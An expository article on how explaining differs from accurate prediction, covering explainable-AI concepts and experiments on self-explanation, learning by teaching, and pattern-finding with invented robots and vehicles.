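# Explanation and human learning: how understanding differs from accurate prediction

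## What do explanation, understanding and prediction mean here?

Researchers who study explanation and human learning ask what people gain when they work out, or are told, why something happens. Part of the gain is better prediction. But people can predict well without knowing why something happens, or know a good deal about why and still predict badly, so researchers try to measure understanding and accuracy separately.

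Psychologists study understanding with experiments, many of which ask participants to explain the material they are studying. Philosophers argue over what understanding is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), modern philosophers of knowledge largely neglected the topic until the end of the twentieth century, while philosophers of science such as Carl Hempel distrusted it because they thought understanding was little more than a feeling. Computer scientists study explanation because many AI systems give accurate answers in ways that nobody can follow. The field of explainable AI (XAI) tries to make those answers intelligible to the people who use them.

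### Explanation as an answer and as an activity

"Explanation" can mean an answer to a "why" or "how" question, or the mental work of looking for one. Lombrozo (2012), in *Explanation and Abductive Inference*, calls the answer a product and the work a process. Either can occur without the other. Suppose a loaf of bread fails to rise, and the baker spends an afternoon going back over what she did without finding the reason. She has gone through the process but has no product. If a neighbour then glances at the yeast packet and tells her the yeast was dead, she has an explanation, quite possibly a correct one, without having done the work that produced it.

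The difference matters when interpreting experiments, because someone who reads an explanation gets the product without going through the process of generating it. Lombrozo notes that reading an explanation and generating one could affect learning differently. Self-explanation means explaining material to oneself while studying it, whether spontaneously or because a teacher or experimenter asks.

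Most "why" questions also imply a comparison. Asked why he robbed banks, the bank robber Willie Sutton supposedly replied, "Because that's where the money is." As Lombrozo points out, this explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything. Similarly, in the baker's case, dead yeast explains why today's loaf stayed flat when yesterday's rose, but only if yesterday's yeast was alive. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from the social sciences and found such comparisons throughout. He also found that people rarely want the complete cause of an event. They pick out one or two causes, and a statistic such as "one loaf in twenty fails" doesn't satisfy them without an underlying cause.

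### Kinds of understanding

Philosophers distinguish understanding why or how something is the case, such as why a loaf stayed flat, from understanding a whole subject, such as fermentation. Khalifa, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences*, call the first explanatory understanding and the second objectual understanding.

A person can know why something happens without understanding why. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describes a man who has often heard that greenhouse gases cause global warming but has never thought about how. He knows why the earth is warming but does not understand why, because he cannot say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped or if a volcano the size of Krakatoa erupted. Explanatory understanding therefore means grasping why something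 happens well enough to answer questions about new cases, changes and interventions. It comes in degrees, and a modest amount can require very little explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who arrives late and says only "traffic", which is enough because the listener already knows about roads and rush hours.

That example suggests that the two kinds differ mainly in scale, since even the one-word answer depends on a wider body of knowledge. Páez accepts a similar argument from the philosopher Stephen Grimm and concludes that nobody can understand a single decision of an AI model without some understanding of the model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a research manifesto, however, leaves open the possibility that different mental processes underlie the two kinds.

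A separate distinction is between understanding what a thing is for and understanding how it works. *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding* (Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, 2019) gives the example of an alarm clock, which beeps because a circuit closes between a power source and a buzzer, and also to wake its owner. A fawn has white spots because of its genes and prenatal environment, and also because spots hide it from predators on sun-flecked ground. Someone can have either kind of understanding without the other, as most owners of alarm clocks do when they know what the beep is for but could not draw the circuit.

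Whether people explain something by its purpose or its mechanism is associated with what they expect of new cases. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld describe an experiment by Lombrozo and Gwynne in which people read about an invented plant, the narp. A gene causes its speckled pattern, and the pattern attracts butterflies that help pollinate it. Participants wrote one sentence on why narps have speckles, and could mention the gene, the butterflies or both. They then judged whether other features of the pattern, such as high contrast, would also appear in another plant that shared the gene or in one that attracted butterflies. People who had mentioned the purpose, attracting butterflies, were more likely than the rest to expect the feature in the plant that also attracted them. Participants chose their own explanations, so the choice may reflect an existing habit of thought rather than cause the later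 judgement. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld conclude that purpose and mechanism are clearly different things to understand, but argue only tentatively that they require different kinds of understanding.

Writers on AI use "functional understanding" in another sense, to mean knowing which inputs go with which outputs without knowing what happens in between. Páez thinks explainable AI should aim for much more than this, but *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* allows that it might be enough for most users in many situations.

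### Who understands what

A claim that somebody "understands AI" or "understands the disease" is usually too vague to test. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) propose specifying an understander, a target, and a relation between them. They devised this scheme for asking what machines understand, and they also apply it to what people understand about machines. They leave open whether their accounts of understanding extend to human understanding in general.

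When a doctor reads chest scans with an AI system, the one who understands could be the doctor alone, the doctor with access to the system, or the doctor and the system as one unit. Chen and colleagues draw the same distinction for logic students with and without pencil and paper. A doctor who can answer questions about pneumonia while the system is running may be unable to do so when it is down. The target of understanding could be pneumonia, one output of the system (such as why it flagged a particular scan), or the system as a whole. Understanding one target better does not necessarily improve understanding of another.

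The relation is harder to define. On what Chen and colleagues call model-based accounts, understanding consists in having an internal model, which for a person is a mental model, of how the parts of the target depend on one another. On ability-based accounts, it consists in what the understander can do. Some philosophers also require that the understander acquired the model or ability in the right way, or has a certain conscious experience. Experiments on people mostly measure what they can do. On an ability-based account, success on a good test is understanding, or part of it. On a model-based account, success is evidence of a mental model that the experimenter cannot observe directly.

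How much understanding is enough depends on the job. De Jong and De Haro (2025), in *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment*, compare a taxi driver with a mechanic. The driver understands the car well enough to drive it for a living, but not well enough to deal with a breakdown.

### Predictive accuracy

Predictive accuracy is how often or how closely predictions match what happens. For yes-or-no questions it is usually the percentage correct, and for quantities it is an average of the errors. Researchers normally measure it on new cases of the same kind as those used for learning.

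An example from Chen and colleagues shows why. They imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. One looks up the answer in a table of past measurements and gets 83% of a test right. The other computes the distance as *d* = ½*gt*², where *t* is the time and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The formula ignores air resistance, and this system gets 76%. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is familiar from classrooms. If the systems were two pupils, one who had memorised the table and one who had grasped the law, the memoriser would do better on the test. But if they were asked about 1.5 seconds, which is not in the table, the memoriser could not answer, while the other pupil could work out ½ × 9.8 × 1.5², or about 11 metres.

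Testing on old cases thus rewards memory. The corresponding fault in machine learning is overfitting, where a model matches the quirks of its training examples so closely that it does worse on other examples. Developers guard against it by holding back some cases and testing the model on them.

Accurate predictions on held-back cases do not guarantee understanding. In a city where nine days in ten are dry, a forecaster who says "dry" every morning will be right about 90% of the time, on new days as well as old ones, even if they know nothing about the weather. Cases of a different kind, such as days when a storm front is approaching, would be a better test. Philosophers disagree about whether accuracy across a wide enough range of cases would amount to understanding.

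### Tests that can separate understanding from accuracy

Five sorts of question go beyond asking for another prediction of the familiar kind. The table puts each of them to the baker.

| Test | What the person has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Use what they learned on problems that differ from those practised | Adapt the method to rye dough after practising only with wheat |
| Predicting an intervention | Say what will follow if someone changes one thing | What will happen if the dough goes into the fridge for the first hour? |
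| "What if" questions | Say how a case would have turned out if something had been different | Would yesterday's flat loaf have risen with fresh yeast? |
| Spotting errors | Find the fault in a claim, a procedure or an answer | A recipe says to stir the yeast into boiling water |
| Stating the rule | Put the general principle into words | Yeast gives off gas as it feeds on sugars, and the dough traps the gas |

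Asking someone to state the rule is the easiest test of understanding to set, and probably the easiest to pass without understanding. Khalifa and colleagues report that nearly all philosophers agree a person can memorize a correct explanation without understanding it. People who do understand can also fail the test. Páez gives the example of someone who has watched a working model of the solar system and sees why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, but could not put the reason into words.

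Spotting errors takes deeper understanding. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a short computer program that prints a counting song about 99 bottles, taking one away each verse. A learner with a shallow grasp can say that the program prints the song, and can make it start at 77. A learner with a deeper grasp notices that near the end it will print "1 bottles", and one who also has the practical skill can rearrange the code to fix it. The output looks right for almost the whole song, so a learner who checked only a few verses could miss the fault.

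The other tests have weaknesses too. Learners who practise "what if" questions can end up memorising the answers, and a transfer problem may resemble the practice problems more than the experimenter thinks. Results are more convincing when several tests agree.

To test whether a person understands an AI system, researchers often use forward simulation, in which the person predicts what the system will output. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that someone can reproduce a process step by step without understanding what it is doing, so correct predictions do not prove that the person understands the system.

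### Opaque models and AI explanations

A model is opaque when a person cannot follow how it gets from input to output, even with full access to it. A model that a company keeps secret is not opaque in this sense if people could follow it once they saw it. The standard example of an opaque model is the deep neural network, which turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic on stored numbers called weights. Anyone with the file can read every weight, but Páez argues that this would not let them understand why the network made a particular decision. Chen and colleagues add that the engineers who build such systems cannot understand this either.

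How opaque a model is depends partly on its size and partly on the reader. Even a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that seems far more transparent than a neural network, is impossible for anyone to follow if it is deep enough. A reader without the relevant background may not understand even a small one.

An AI explanation is information for a person about why an AI system produced an output. Suppose a model refuses someone a loan. The main kinds would look like this:

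- Highlighted inputs show which parts of the application counted most, such as income or missed payments. For an image, the equivalent is a map of the regions that most affected the output.
- Examples show past applications that the model treats as most similar to this one.
- Simplified rules come from a second, smaller model that imitates the large one over some range of cases, and read like "refuse if income is low and there are two missed payments".
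- Written reasons give the grounds for the refusal in a sentence or two of ordinary language.

A fifth kind, the counterfactual explanation, describes a change that would have reversed the output, such as a somewhat higher income. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) used loan applications to compare it with explanations based on inputs, examples and rules.

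One system can combine several kinds of explanation. Miller describes an imaginary program that labels a picture as a spider. When a user asks why the label isn't beetle, the program answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, and it marks the legs on the picture.

An AI explanation may be false. Its faithfulness is how closely it matches what determined the model's output. A written reason can be fluent and plausible even when the model relied on something else. Simplified rules for the model's behavior may hold only for a limited range of cases, which misleads users who do not know where that range ends.

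### Effect size *g*

Experiments on learning use tests of different lengths and difficulty, so a four-point gain in one study may not mean the same as a four-point gain in another. The effect size *g* puts gains on a common scale by dividing the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average.

Suppose students who explain a text to themselves average 74 on a test, students who read it twice average 70, and the standard deviation is 10. Then *g* is (74 − 70) ÷ 10, or 0.4. (Strictly, *g* includes a downward correction for small samples, about 2% with twenty students in each group.) If the scores follow a bell curve, the average self-explainer does better than about 66% of the students who only reread. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If the standard deviation were 20, the same four-point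 difference would give a *g* of only 0.2. A negative *g* would mean that the students who explained did worse.

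## Does explaining something help people learn it?

Explaining something does help people learn it on average, but the size of the benefit depends a good deal on what the comparison students do instead. Psychologists call this benefit the self-explanation effect, a name that comes from a study of eight people learning physics.

For *Self-Explanations* (1989), Chi, Bassok and colleagues used a campus advertisement to recruit eight students who had never taken a college physics course. The students studied the opening chapters of a standard textbook until they could answer questions on them correctly, then moved on to Newton's laws of motion and three worked examples. Worked examples tend to leave out the reasons for each step. In one of the three, about a weight hanging from strings, the second line was an instruction to treat the knot where three strings meet as "the body", with no reason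 given. The reason is that the knot is at rest, so the forces from the strings must cancel there, and the remaining steps depend on this. After every line, the researchers invited the students to explain to themselves what they had understood, but the students often made no comment.

The students then solved problems of their own. The four who did best averaged 82% and had produced 15.3 explanations per example, compared with 46% and 2.8 for the other four. The stronger students connected the steps to principles in the text and noticed when they didn't understand something, while the weaker ones kept going back to the examples for help.

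This doesn't show that explaining caused the learning. The students chose how much to explain, and someone who already understands the physics has more to say about it.

### Prompting students to explain

To test whether explaining itself helps, researchers have to tell some students to explain. Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994), in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, gave 24 eighth-graders a 101-sentence passage on the human circulatory system. Fourteen explained each sentence aloud after reading it, and at 22 points the experimenter also asked them what some part, such as a chamber of the heart, was for. The other ten read the passage twice. All the students took one test before reading and another in a later session, with at least a week between sessions. They could consult the passage during the second test.

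Some questions, such as what haemoglobin transports, could be answered from a single sentence in the passage, and others required students to combine two or more sentences. Harder questions required information that was not in the passage. One asked why the vein from the lungs to the heart has no valve, and another asked why a snake bite on the ankle can kill someone quickly.

The prompted students' scores rose by 32 percentage points and the other students' by 22. On the harder questions alone, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. The gap is about ten points in both cases, which suggests that explaining helped about as much with the easy questions as with the harder ones. Chi and colleagues treat the harder questions as the more sensitive measure, which is true in proportional terms, since the prompted students gained nearly twice as much as the others on those questions.

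Better evidence of understanding comes from what the students thought the blood was doing. Before reading, half of them believed in a single loop, in which blood goes from the heart to the body and back. In fact there are two loops, because blood also travels from the heart to the lungs and returns before going out to the body. By the end, eight of the 14 prompted students had a full and correct picture of this, compared with two of nine who only read. (The tenth reader had it right from the start.)

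Chi and colleagues also compared the four prompted students who explained most with four who explained little. Those who explained most gained 33 points on the harder questions, and the others gained 17. All four who explained most ended up with the correct picture of the two loops, but only one of the others did. This comparison has the same weakness as the physics study, because the students again decided for themselves how much to say.

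About a quarter of the explanations were wrong, both in this experiment and in the physics study. Chi and colleagues found the same pattern of results when they excluded the wrong explanations from their analysis, and concluded that the errors had done no harm. They suggest that a wrong explanation may even be useful, because later sentences in the text will contradict it and the student may notice. That seems plausible if the student has a correct text to keep reading, but less so otherwise.

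The accuracy of the explanations may also matter. A chapter on worked examples, *learning from examples via self explanations* (2018), links the benefit to how accurate and complete the explanations are. The counts from the circulation experiment fit that view. The heavy explainers averaged 61 correct explanations out of 87, or 70%, and the light explainers 14 out of 29, or just under half. The students who learned most both explained more and were right more often, and groups of four are too small to show which of the two mattered.

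### The average over many experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into a weighted average. *Inducing self-explanation* (Bisra, 2020) gives the full account of one that Bisra and her colleagues first published in 2018. They found 69 usable experimental comparisons between learners who were prompted or instructed to explain and learners who were not. The comparisons came from 64 research reports and included 5,917 participants.

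The average effect was *g* = 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.65. If scores follow a bell curve, the average prompted learner did better than about 71% of the comparison learners. That average covers very different experiments, however, and the results varied by much more than chance would produce. Part of the variation came from what the comparison group did:

| What the comparison learners had | Comparisons | Average *g* |
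|---|---|---|
| No explanation or activity beyond the basic task | 41 | 0.67 |
| A mixture of the other kinds | 15 | 0.46 |
| Ready-made explanations | 6 | 0.35 |
| Another study technique | 7 | 0.30 |

The figure of 0.55 thus comes largely from experiments in which the comparison learners did nothing extra. When they used another technique, the advantage of explaining fell to 0.30, which is fairly small. The smaller figure is probably more useful to a student deciding how to study, since students who don't explain the material will usually study it some other way.

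The kind of prompt may also matter. Prompts to define or elaborate a concept had an average effect of 0.87, and prompts to justify a choice averaged 0.42. Prompts to explain one's own planning or performance averaged 0.19, which is too close to zero to count as a benefit. Only the difference between 0.87 and 0.19 was statistically reliable. Some of the other categories contain only one or two experiments, so their averages are weak evidence. For example, the averages for fill-in-the-blank prompts (0.90) and multiple-choice prompts (0.24) each come from two comparisons.

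Learners studying a text gained more (0.79) than those solving problems (0.48) or studying worked examples (0.36), the material with which Chi and colleagues first noticed the effect. Again, the differences could be due to chance. Ordinary prose may leave learners more to explain than a worked solution does, but the meta-analysis can't establish this.

Bisra followed up with an online experiment on 126 people. Some received general prompts to explain what they were reading, some received prompts about particular content, and the rest received none. People given general prompts did better on short-answer comprehension questions than either of the other groups, perhaps because they could choose to explain whatever they had not understood. The three groups did about equally well on a test of free recall.

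Across the meta-analysis, explaining did not clearly help understanding more than memory. Bisra and her colleagues had expected a small benefit on tests of comprehension and recall and a larger one on tests of inference and transfer. The average effect was 0.50 for recall and 0.53 for transfer. The average for inference was 1.79, but it came from two experiments with 78 people in total. The pooled results show only that self-explanation raises scores on most kinds of tests, so any claim that it builds understanding in particular has to rely on individual experiments.

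### Extra time and missing studies

Explaining takes time. In the circulation experiment, Chi and colleagues had the comparison group read the passage twice to even out the study time, but the prompted students still spent an average of two hours and five minutes on it, compared with one hour and six minutes for the readers. Bisra points out that students who needed longer could also come back for another session, and that people tend to remember material better when they spread their study over several days.

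Most researchers have not reported enough to check how much extra study time matters. Of the 69 comparisons, 47 lacked usable data comparing study times. In 16, the explainers took longer, and the average effect was 0.72. In five, the times were equal, and the average effect was 0.41. With only five comparisons in the equal-time group, the difference could be chance, but we would expect a smaller effect in that group if some of the benefit came from extra study.

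To test whether extra study time explains the benefit, McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson gave one group of elementary-school children additional mathematics practice problems to fill the time that the others spent explaining. According to Bisra, the two groups then did about equally well on most measures. But when researchers pooled experiments on mathematics learning, the effect of explaining was no smaller in those that had controlled for time. Extra time probably accounts for some of the benefit, but the average effect of 0.41 when study times were equal suggests that it doesn't account for all of it.

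Another worry is publication bias. If experiments that find no effect go unpublished, the average of the published ones will be too high. Bisra calculated that it would take 6,028 missing studies with no effect to make the overall result statistically insignificant, and 274 to bring the average below 0.1. It is hard to believe that so many unpublished experiments exist, so the true effect is very unlikely to be zero. It could still be well below 0.55, because far fewer missing studies would be enough to inflate the average.

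Neither calculation shows how long the learning lasts. Bisra and her colleagues analysed 20 features of the experiments, but not the delay before the test. In the 2017 mathematics meta-analysis, which Bisra also discusses, prompts to explain brought a small to moderate improvement on tests straight after the lesson, in carrying out procedures, grasping concepts and adapting procedures to new problems. The evidence was much more limited for delayed tests and for lessons in ordinary classrooms. The benefits were larger when training or a partly structured answer helped students produce good explanations.

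The limited evidence does not show that explaining has no lasting effect, and the circulation experiment offers modest support for one, since its students took their test at least a week after they began reading. However, they had the passage in front of them. Later guidance for teachers adds little. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) repeats the 2018 averages but mistakenly gives the effect in East Asian studies as 1.91 instead of 1.19. There is still little evidence on whether explaining a chapter today will help in an exam next term.

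### Producing an explanation or being given one

A student who explains a text ends up with an explanation, which a student who only reads the text lacks. LearnLab's *Hausmann Study*, a project page on an experiment about this, objects that the comparison groups in the early research had no explanations at all. Students might have learned just as much if someone had given them the explanations. In the terms of the previous section, the benefit might come entirely from the product rather than the process.

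Across six comparisons in Bisra's meta-analysis, learners prompted to explain did better than learners given scripted explanations of the same points, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. LearnLab's preliminary results also favour self-explanation. If the benefit came only from the content of the explanation, given explanations should usually do better, since a teacher's explanation is more likely to be correct and complete.

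The modest advantage for producing explanations in one set of six studies is not dependable. Bisra describes an experiment by de Koning and colleagues in which people who produced explanations and people who received them did equally well on memory and transfer, but those who received them did better on questions that required inference. Wittwer and Renkl's 2010 meta-analysis examined whether given explanations help people who learn from examples. In the six studies where the comparison group was prompted to self-explain, given explanations made no difference.

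For classroom evidence, Chi and colleagues cite Webb's review of 19 studies of pupils learning mathematics and computing in small groups. Pupils who gave detailed explanations to others tended to achieve more, while receiving such explanations was seldom related to achievement. But pupils who are good at mathematics are presumably the ones others ask for help, so, as in the physics study, explaining may not have caused the higher achievement.

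Students may benefit from both producing explanations and being given them. Bisra also describes an experiment by Cho and Jonassen in which given explanations and self-explanations worked equally well, and students learned most when they wrote their own explanation and then compared it with a given one. Producing an explanation is of limited use to people who know too little to produce a decent one, and they would presumably learn more from being given one.

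### Teaching somebody who isn't there

Teachers often say that they only understood a subject once they had to teach it. When the pupil is in the room, it is hard to tell how much of this understanding comes from explaining and how much from the pupil's questions, so researchers have asked students to teach someone absent or imaginary, usually by recording a video. *Learning-by-Teaching Without Audience Presence or Interaction* (Lachner, Hoogerheide and colleagues, 2021) reviews these experiments and reports most effects as *d*, which is *g* without the correction for small samples.

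Teaching a lesson to others has produced large gains in some studies. Fiorella and Mayer had university students learn about the Doppler effect, the change in pitch as a siren goes past, and then teach the lesson on video. These students outscored a control group by 0.82 standard deviations on an immediate test and, in a second experiment, by 0.79 on a delayed one. In a study by Hoogerheide and colleagues, students who taught a lesson on logical reasoning scored 0.70 to 0.79 standard deviations higher on transfer than students who had studied for a test.

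In other experiments, explaining did not help. Fukaya twice found no gain in comprehension from explaining everyday devices aloud. Teaching on video did not improve people's golf putting or basketball free throws either. Writing may also work less well than speaking. Students who explained aloud how a combustion engine works did better on transfer by 0.67 than those who explained it in writing, seemingly because they elaborated more.

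Teaching from memory requires recalling the material, which helps people learn it whether or not they explain it. Koh and colleagues separated the effects of recalling and explaining. Students who only recalled the lesson did better than a control group by 0.91, and students who taught it from memory did better by 0.84. Those who taught it without having to recall it did worse than those who only recalled it. This suggests that explaining to an imaginary pupil adds little to the benefit of recall. However, Jacob and colleagues found that explaining a difficult text on immunology led to better transfer than recalling it, by 0.36, while an easier text on reproduction showed no difference. Perhaps explaining helps more when the material is difficult.

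People may not need an audience to learn by explaining. In an experiment by Roscoe and Chi, students who explained a text about the human eye to themselves understood it much better than those who taught it on video, with a difference of 1.64. Lachner and colleagues compared the two approaches in two experiments. Self-explanation produced better transfer in one, by 0.59, and the approaches did not differ in the other.

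Their review includes discouraging results from experiments that were unpublished at the time. In one, students studied worked examples on electric circuits, and some then taught the material on video for a real student to watch later. Those who taught did worse on transfer, by 0.70, than students who studied the examples again, and were more agitated. In a second experiment, those who taught did worse by 0.60 on the test as a whole. A search limited to journals would have missed both results, which is a reason to be careful with the averages for self-explanation too.

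### What children notice when they explain

An experiment with preschool children gives clearer evidence that explaining changes what people learn as well as how much. Lombrozo ran the study with Cristine Legare and describes it in *The Instrumental Value of Explanations* (2011); the two published it in 2014. The children saw a toy in which a row of coloured gears connected a crank to a fan. The experimenters asked some children to explain the toy and others to observe it for the same length of time, then took it away.

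Children who had explained did better than children who had observed on questions about how the toy worked, such as whether the size and shape of a gear mattered, but they were worse at remembering details irrelevant to the mechanism, such as the colour of a particular gear. Extra study time cannot account for this, because both groups had the same amount. A general increase in attention cannot account for it either, because that should have helped the children who explained remember the colours as well. Explaining seems to have directed their attention to the mechanism and away from everything else.

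Explaining is useful when the mechanism matters, but it is a handicap when someone needs to remember a detail such as which gear was red. This difference may also help explain the pooled results for adults. An experimenter who tests recall of the points that students explained could find a large benefit, while one who tests recall of incidental details could find no benefit or a loss. A meta-analysis that classifies both as "recall" would average the two results.

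In another experiment, by Legare, Wellman and Gelman (2009), preschool children heard about a character choosing between two foods or drinks, such as a vanilla milkshake and a strawberry one. One was contaminated, for example by a leaf that had fallen in. The children had to predict what the character would choose, and to explain a choice the character had made. Lombrozo reports that they often failed to consider the contamination when predicting, but took it into account more often when explaining, mentioning germs or "yucky stuff".

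This is an unusual difference between explanation and prediction, since one might expect a child who can explain a choice to be able to predict it. Part of the reason may be that explaining is easier here. A child asked why the character took the strawberry milkshake has a hint that something was wrong with the vanilla, which a child asked to predict the choice doesn't have. The result therefore doesn't show that explaining made the children better at predicting afterwards. But nobody told them about germs during the experiment, so they evidently already knew about contamination and used that knowledge when asked to explain.

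## How can explaining teach without new evidence?

Explaining can teach people without new evidence because nobody works out everything that follows from what they know. Suppose a woman knows that the clocks went back last night and that her oven clock doesn't adjust itself. She may still start dinner an hour early. If she tries to explain why the oven and her phone show different times, she will put the two facts together.

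Lombrozo compares learning by explaining to thought experiments, in which people also seem to discover something without new data. She suggests that explaining either brings out a consequence of what someone already believes or puts the belief into a more usable form. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms for this, and more than one may operate in the same lesson.

### Filling gaps and repairing a mental model

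Textbooks leave a lot out. A diagram of the heart may show a thicker wall on the left than on the right, without an explanation. A student who tries to explain the difference can use the text's statement that the left side pumps blood around the whole body and the right side only to the lungs. She can then infer that the left wall is thicker because that side has to push harder.

Explaining may also help people correct a wrong mental model. A student who believes that blood travels in a single loop can read about the lungs several times without noticing a conflict. If she has to explain how blood gets its oxygen, she has to decide where the lungs fit in, and she starts to see the problem with a single loop.

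The circulation experiment by Chi and colleagues fits this account, but the students had the passage in front of them, so some of the correction must have come from the text. Filling gaps is a clearer example of learning without new evidence.

Explaining may not be the best way to repair a model, either. *Explanation recruits comparison in a category-learning task* (Edwards, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes another experiment on the circulatory system, by Gadgil, Nokes-Malach and Chi. Students who compared an expert's model with a wrong one that matched their own beliefs learned more than students who explained the expert's model. Students who explain a correct model may never notice that it contradicts what they believe.

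### Searching for a pattern that covers every case

People can only repair a mental model if they have one. In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, Williams and Lombrozo (2010) tested whether explaining does anything else by using material that nobody knows anything about, robots from an imaginary planet called Zarn.

They started from the philosophical theory that to explain something is to show how it fits a general pattern. If we say Bob has a cold because he caught a germ from somebody, we treat his cold as one example of how germs spread, a pattern that also covers many other illnesses. On this theory, the more cases a pattern covers, the better the explanation. If ordinary people share this standard, they will look for broad patterns when they try to explain something, and will be dissatisfied with a pattern that leaves cases out.

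Participants studied eight robots, four "glorps" and four "drents". Three of the glorps had square bodies and three of the drents had round ones, so body shape sorted six of the eight robots correctly. The feet sorted all eight, because every glorp had feet with pointed bottoms and every drent had feet with flat bottoms. This rule was harder to spot because no two robots had the same feet.

In the first experiment, participants saw each robot on a screen for 50 seconds and typed either a description of it or an explanation of why it might be a glorp (or drent). In the second, participants saw every robot several times and then spent 90 seconds on each of two robots, either explaining them aloud or saying whatever came to mind. For some people, both robots fitted the body rule, and for others, both were exceptions to it. In the third, participants had two minutes with all eight robots and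 either explained the labels or studied however they liked. Afterwards, with the robots out of sight, the researchers asked everyone what distinguished the two kinds.

| What people did | People | Found the full rule (feet) | Gave the 75% rule (bodies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: explained all eight | 75 | 35% | 19% |
| Experiment 1: described all eight | 75 | 8% | 53% |
| Experiment 2: explained two typical robots | 60 | 37% | 32% |
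| Experiment 2: explained the two exceptions | 60 | 43% | 17% |
| Experiment 2: thought aloud about two typical robots | 60 | 13% | 28% |
| Experiment 2: thought aloud about the two exceptions | 60 | 13% | 37% |
| Experiment 3: explained the labels | 60 | 28% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: studied freely | 60 | 13% | 32% |

In every experiment, people who explained were at least twice as likely to find the full rule, although most still missed it. Noticing an exception was evidently not enough, because people who thought aloud about exceptions did no better than those who thought aloud about typical robots. Explaining the exceptions may have been more useful than explaining typical robots, but the difference (43% versus 37%) could be chance, and only one of the other measures showed a clear advantage.

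Greater attention can't easily account for the benefit. The people who described the robots had just as long with them and mentioned the feet more often. But they tended to write about particular shapes, such as triangles, while people who explained used more general words like "pointy". The prompt also doesn't seem to have hinted that there was a rule to find. In the third experiment, both groups thought it about equally likely that a single feature distinguished all the robots (38% on average for those who explained and 42% for the others).

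When the researchers asked, 23 of the 60 free studiers said they had been trying to work out why particular robots were glorps or drents, without being told to. Of the 60 people who were told to explain, 29 said they had really tried to, and 14 of those found the full rule, compared with three of the other 31. This comparison is weaker than the main one, because people who had found a rule may have been more likely to say that they had looked for one.

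People who explained were also better at sorting new robots whose feet had unfamiliar shapes, which is a modest form of transfer. But their understanding was limited, because they learned that glorps have pointed feet without learning why.

With more realistic material, prior knowledge affects which patterns people find. Edwards and colleagues describe a later experiment in which Williams and Lombrozo used robots that could be sorted by either of two full rules, one about feet and one about antennas. When the labels were "glorp" and "drent", people who explained were more likely to find the antenna rule. When the labels were "indoor" and "outdoor", they were more likely to find the foot rule, presumably because a robot's feet have to suit the ground it walks on. The labels made no difference to people who studied freely.

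### When no pattern covers every case

If explaining makes people look for a pattern that covers every case, it should do harm when there isn't one. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) tested this prediction in *The Hazards of Explanation* by asking 240 people to sort ten vehicles into two kinds, "Dax" and "Kez".

Each vehicle came with a short list of features. One was a colour that no other vehicle had, so participants could learn to sort all ten by memorising the colours. Another feature, such as heavy insulation or a history of use on safaris, indicated that the vehicle suited a cold or a warm climate. Half the participants could sort every vehicle correctly by climate. For the rest, two of the ten were exceptions, and the exceptions changed from round to round, so only the colours were reliable.

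Participants guessed each vehicle's kind, saw the right answer, and then had seven seconds to explain it or think aloud. They stopped after sorting all ten correctly in one round, or after 15 rounds. When the climate rule had exceptions, 52% of the people who explained never managed a perfect round, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. When the rule was reliable, people who explained learned slightly faster, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

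In a second experiment, 164 people learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity. They could memorize names and faces, or use age and personality, which were reliable guides for some participants and had exceptions for others. Half the participants explained each person's behavior as they learned, and the other half knew they would have to explain it later. Explaining made no clear difference when age and personality were reliable guides. When there were exceptions, it increased errors by 0.54 standard deviations. Participants who explained as they learned did especially badly on the exceptions, and were still doing worse on them than the other group in the fifth and final round.

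If explaining makes people search for broad patterns, we would expect both these results and the robot results. In both the robot and vehicle experiments, an obvious rule covered all but two of the cases. People who explained kept looking for a rule that covered everything, or kept applying a rule after seeing it fail. The robots did have a better rule, and people who explained found it more often than those who didn't. The vehicles had no better rule, so the search took time and attention away from the colours. People who explained learned the colours worse, even when the climate rule was reliable. They should have learned them better if explaining simply made people concentrate harder.

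Williams and colleagues designed these tasks to make explaining fail, so the results don't measure how often it fails elsewhere. Ignoring exceptions is sometimes right. Someone who disregards a thermometer's occasional wild readings will predict the weather better than someone who tries to learn from them. But Williams and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kuhn and Katz that used less artificial material. Students who had explained causal claims were later more likely to defend such claims by describing a possible mechanism, while ignoring evidence about whether the cause and effect occurred together. Williams and colleagues suspect the same habit contributes to stereotypes and conspiracy theories, though they didn't test this.

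### Comparing cases

People have to compare glorps to find out what they have in common. Like most "why" questions, "why is this a glorp?" also implies a contrast, in this case with drents. Edwards and colleagues therefore wondered whether explaining helps partly by getting people to compare.

In the first experiment, 157 people studied a similar set of robots online for the same length of time. Some explained why each robot was a glorp or a drent, some listed similarities and differences between pairs of robots of the same kind, some did both, and the rest wrote down their thoughts. People who only explained reported making more comparisons than people told only to compare. They were also more likely to find a full rule. Instructions to compare pairs made people less likely to find one.

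Comparing pairs may have misled people because the feet of any two glorps look different. Someone who compares only two will probably conclude that foot shape doesn't matter, but may notice that all the feet are pointed after looking at all four glorps. In a second experiment, telling people to compare all the members of a kind worked better than telling them to compare pairs. In a third, people's reports of comparing whole groups accounted for part of the link between explaining and finding the rule.

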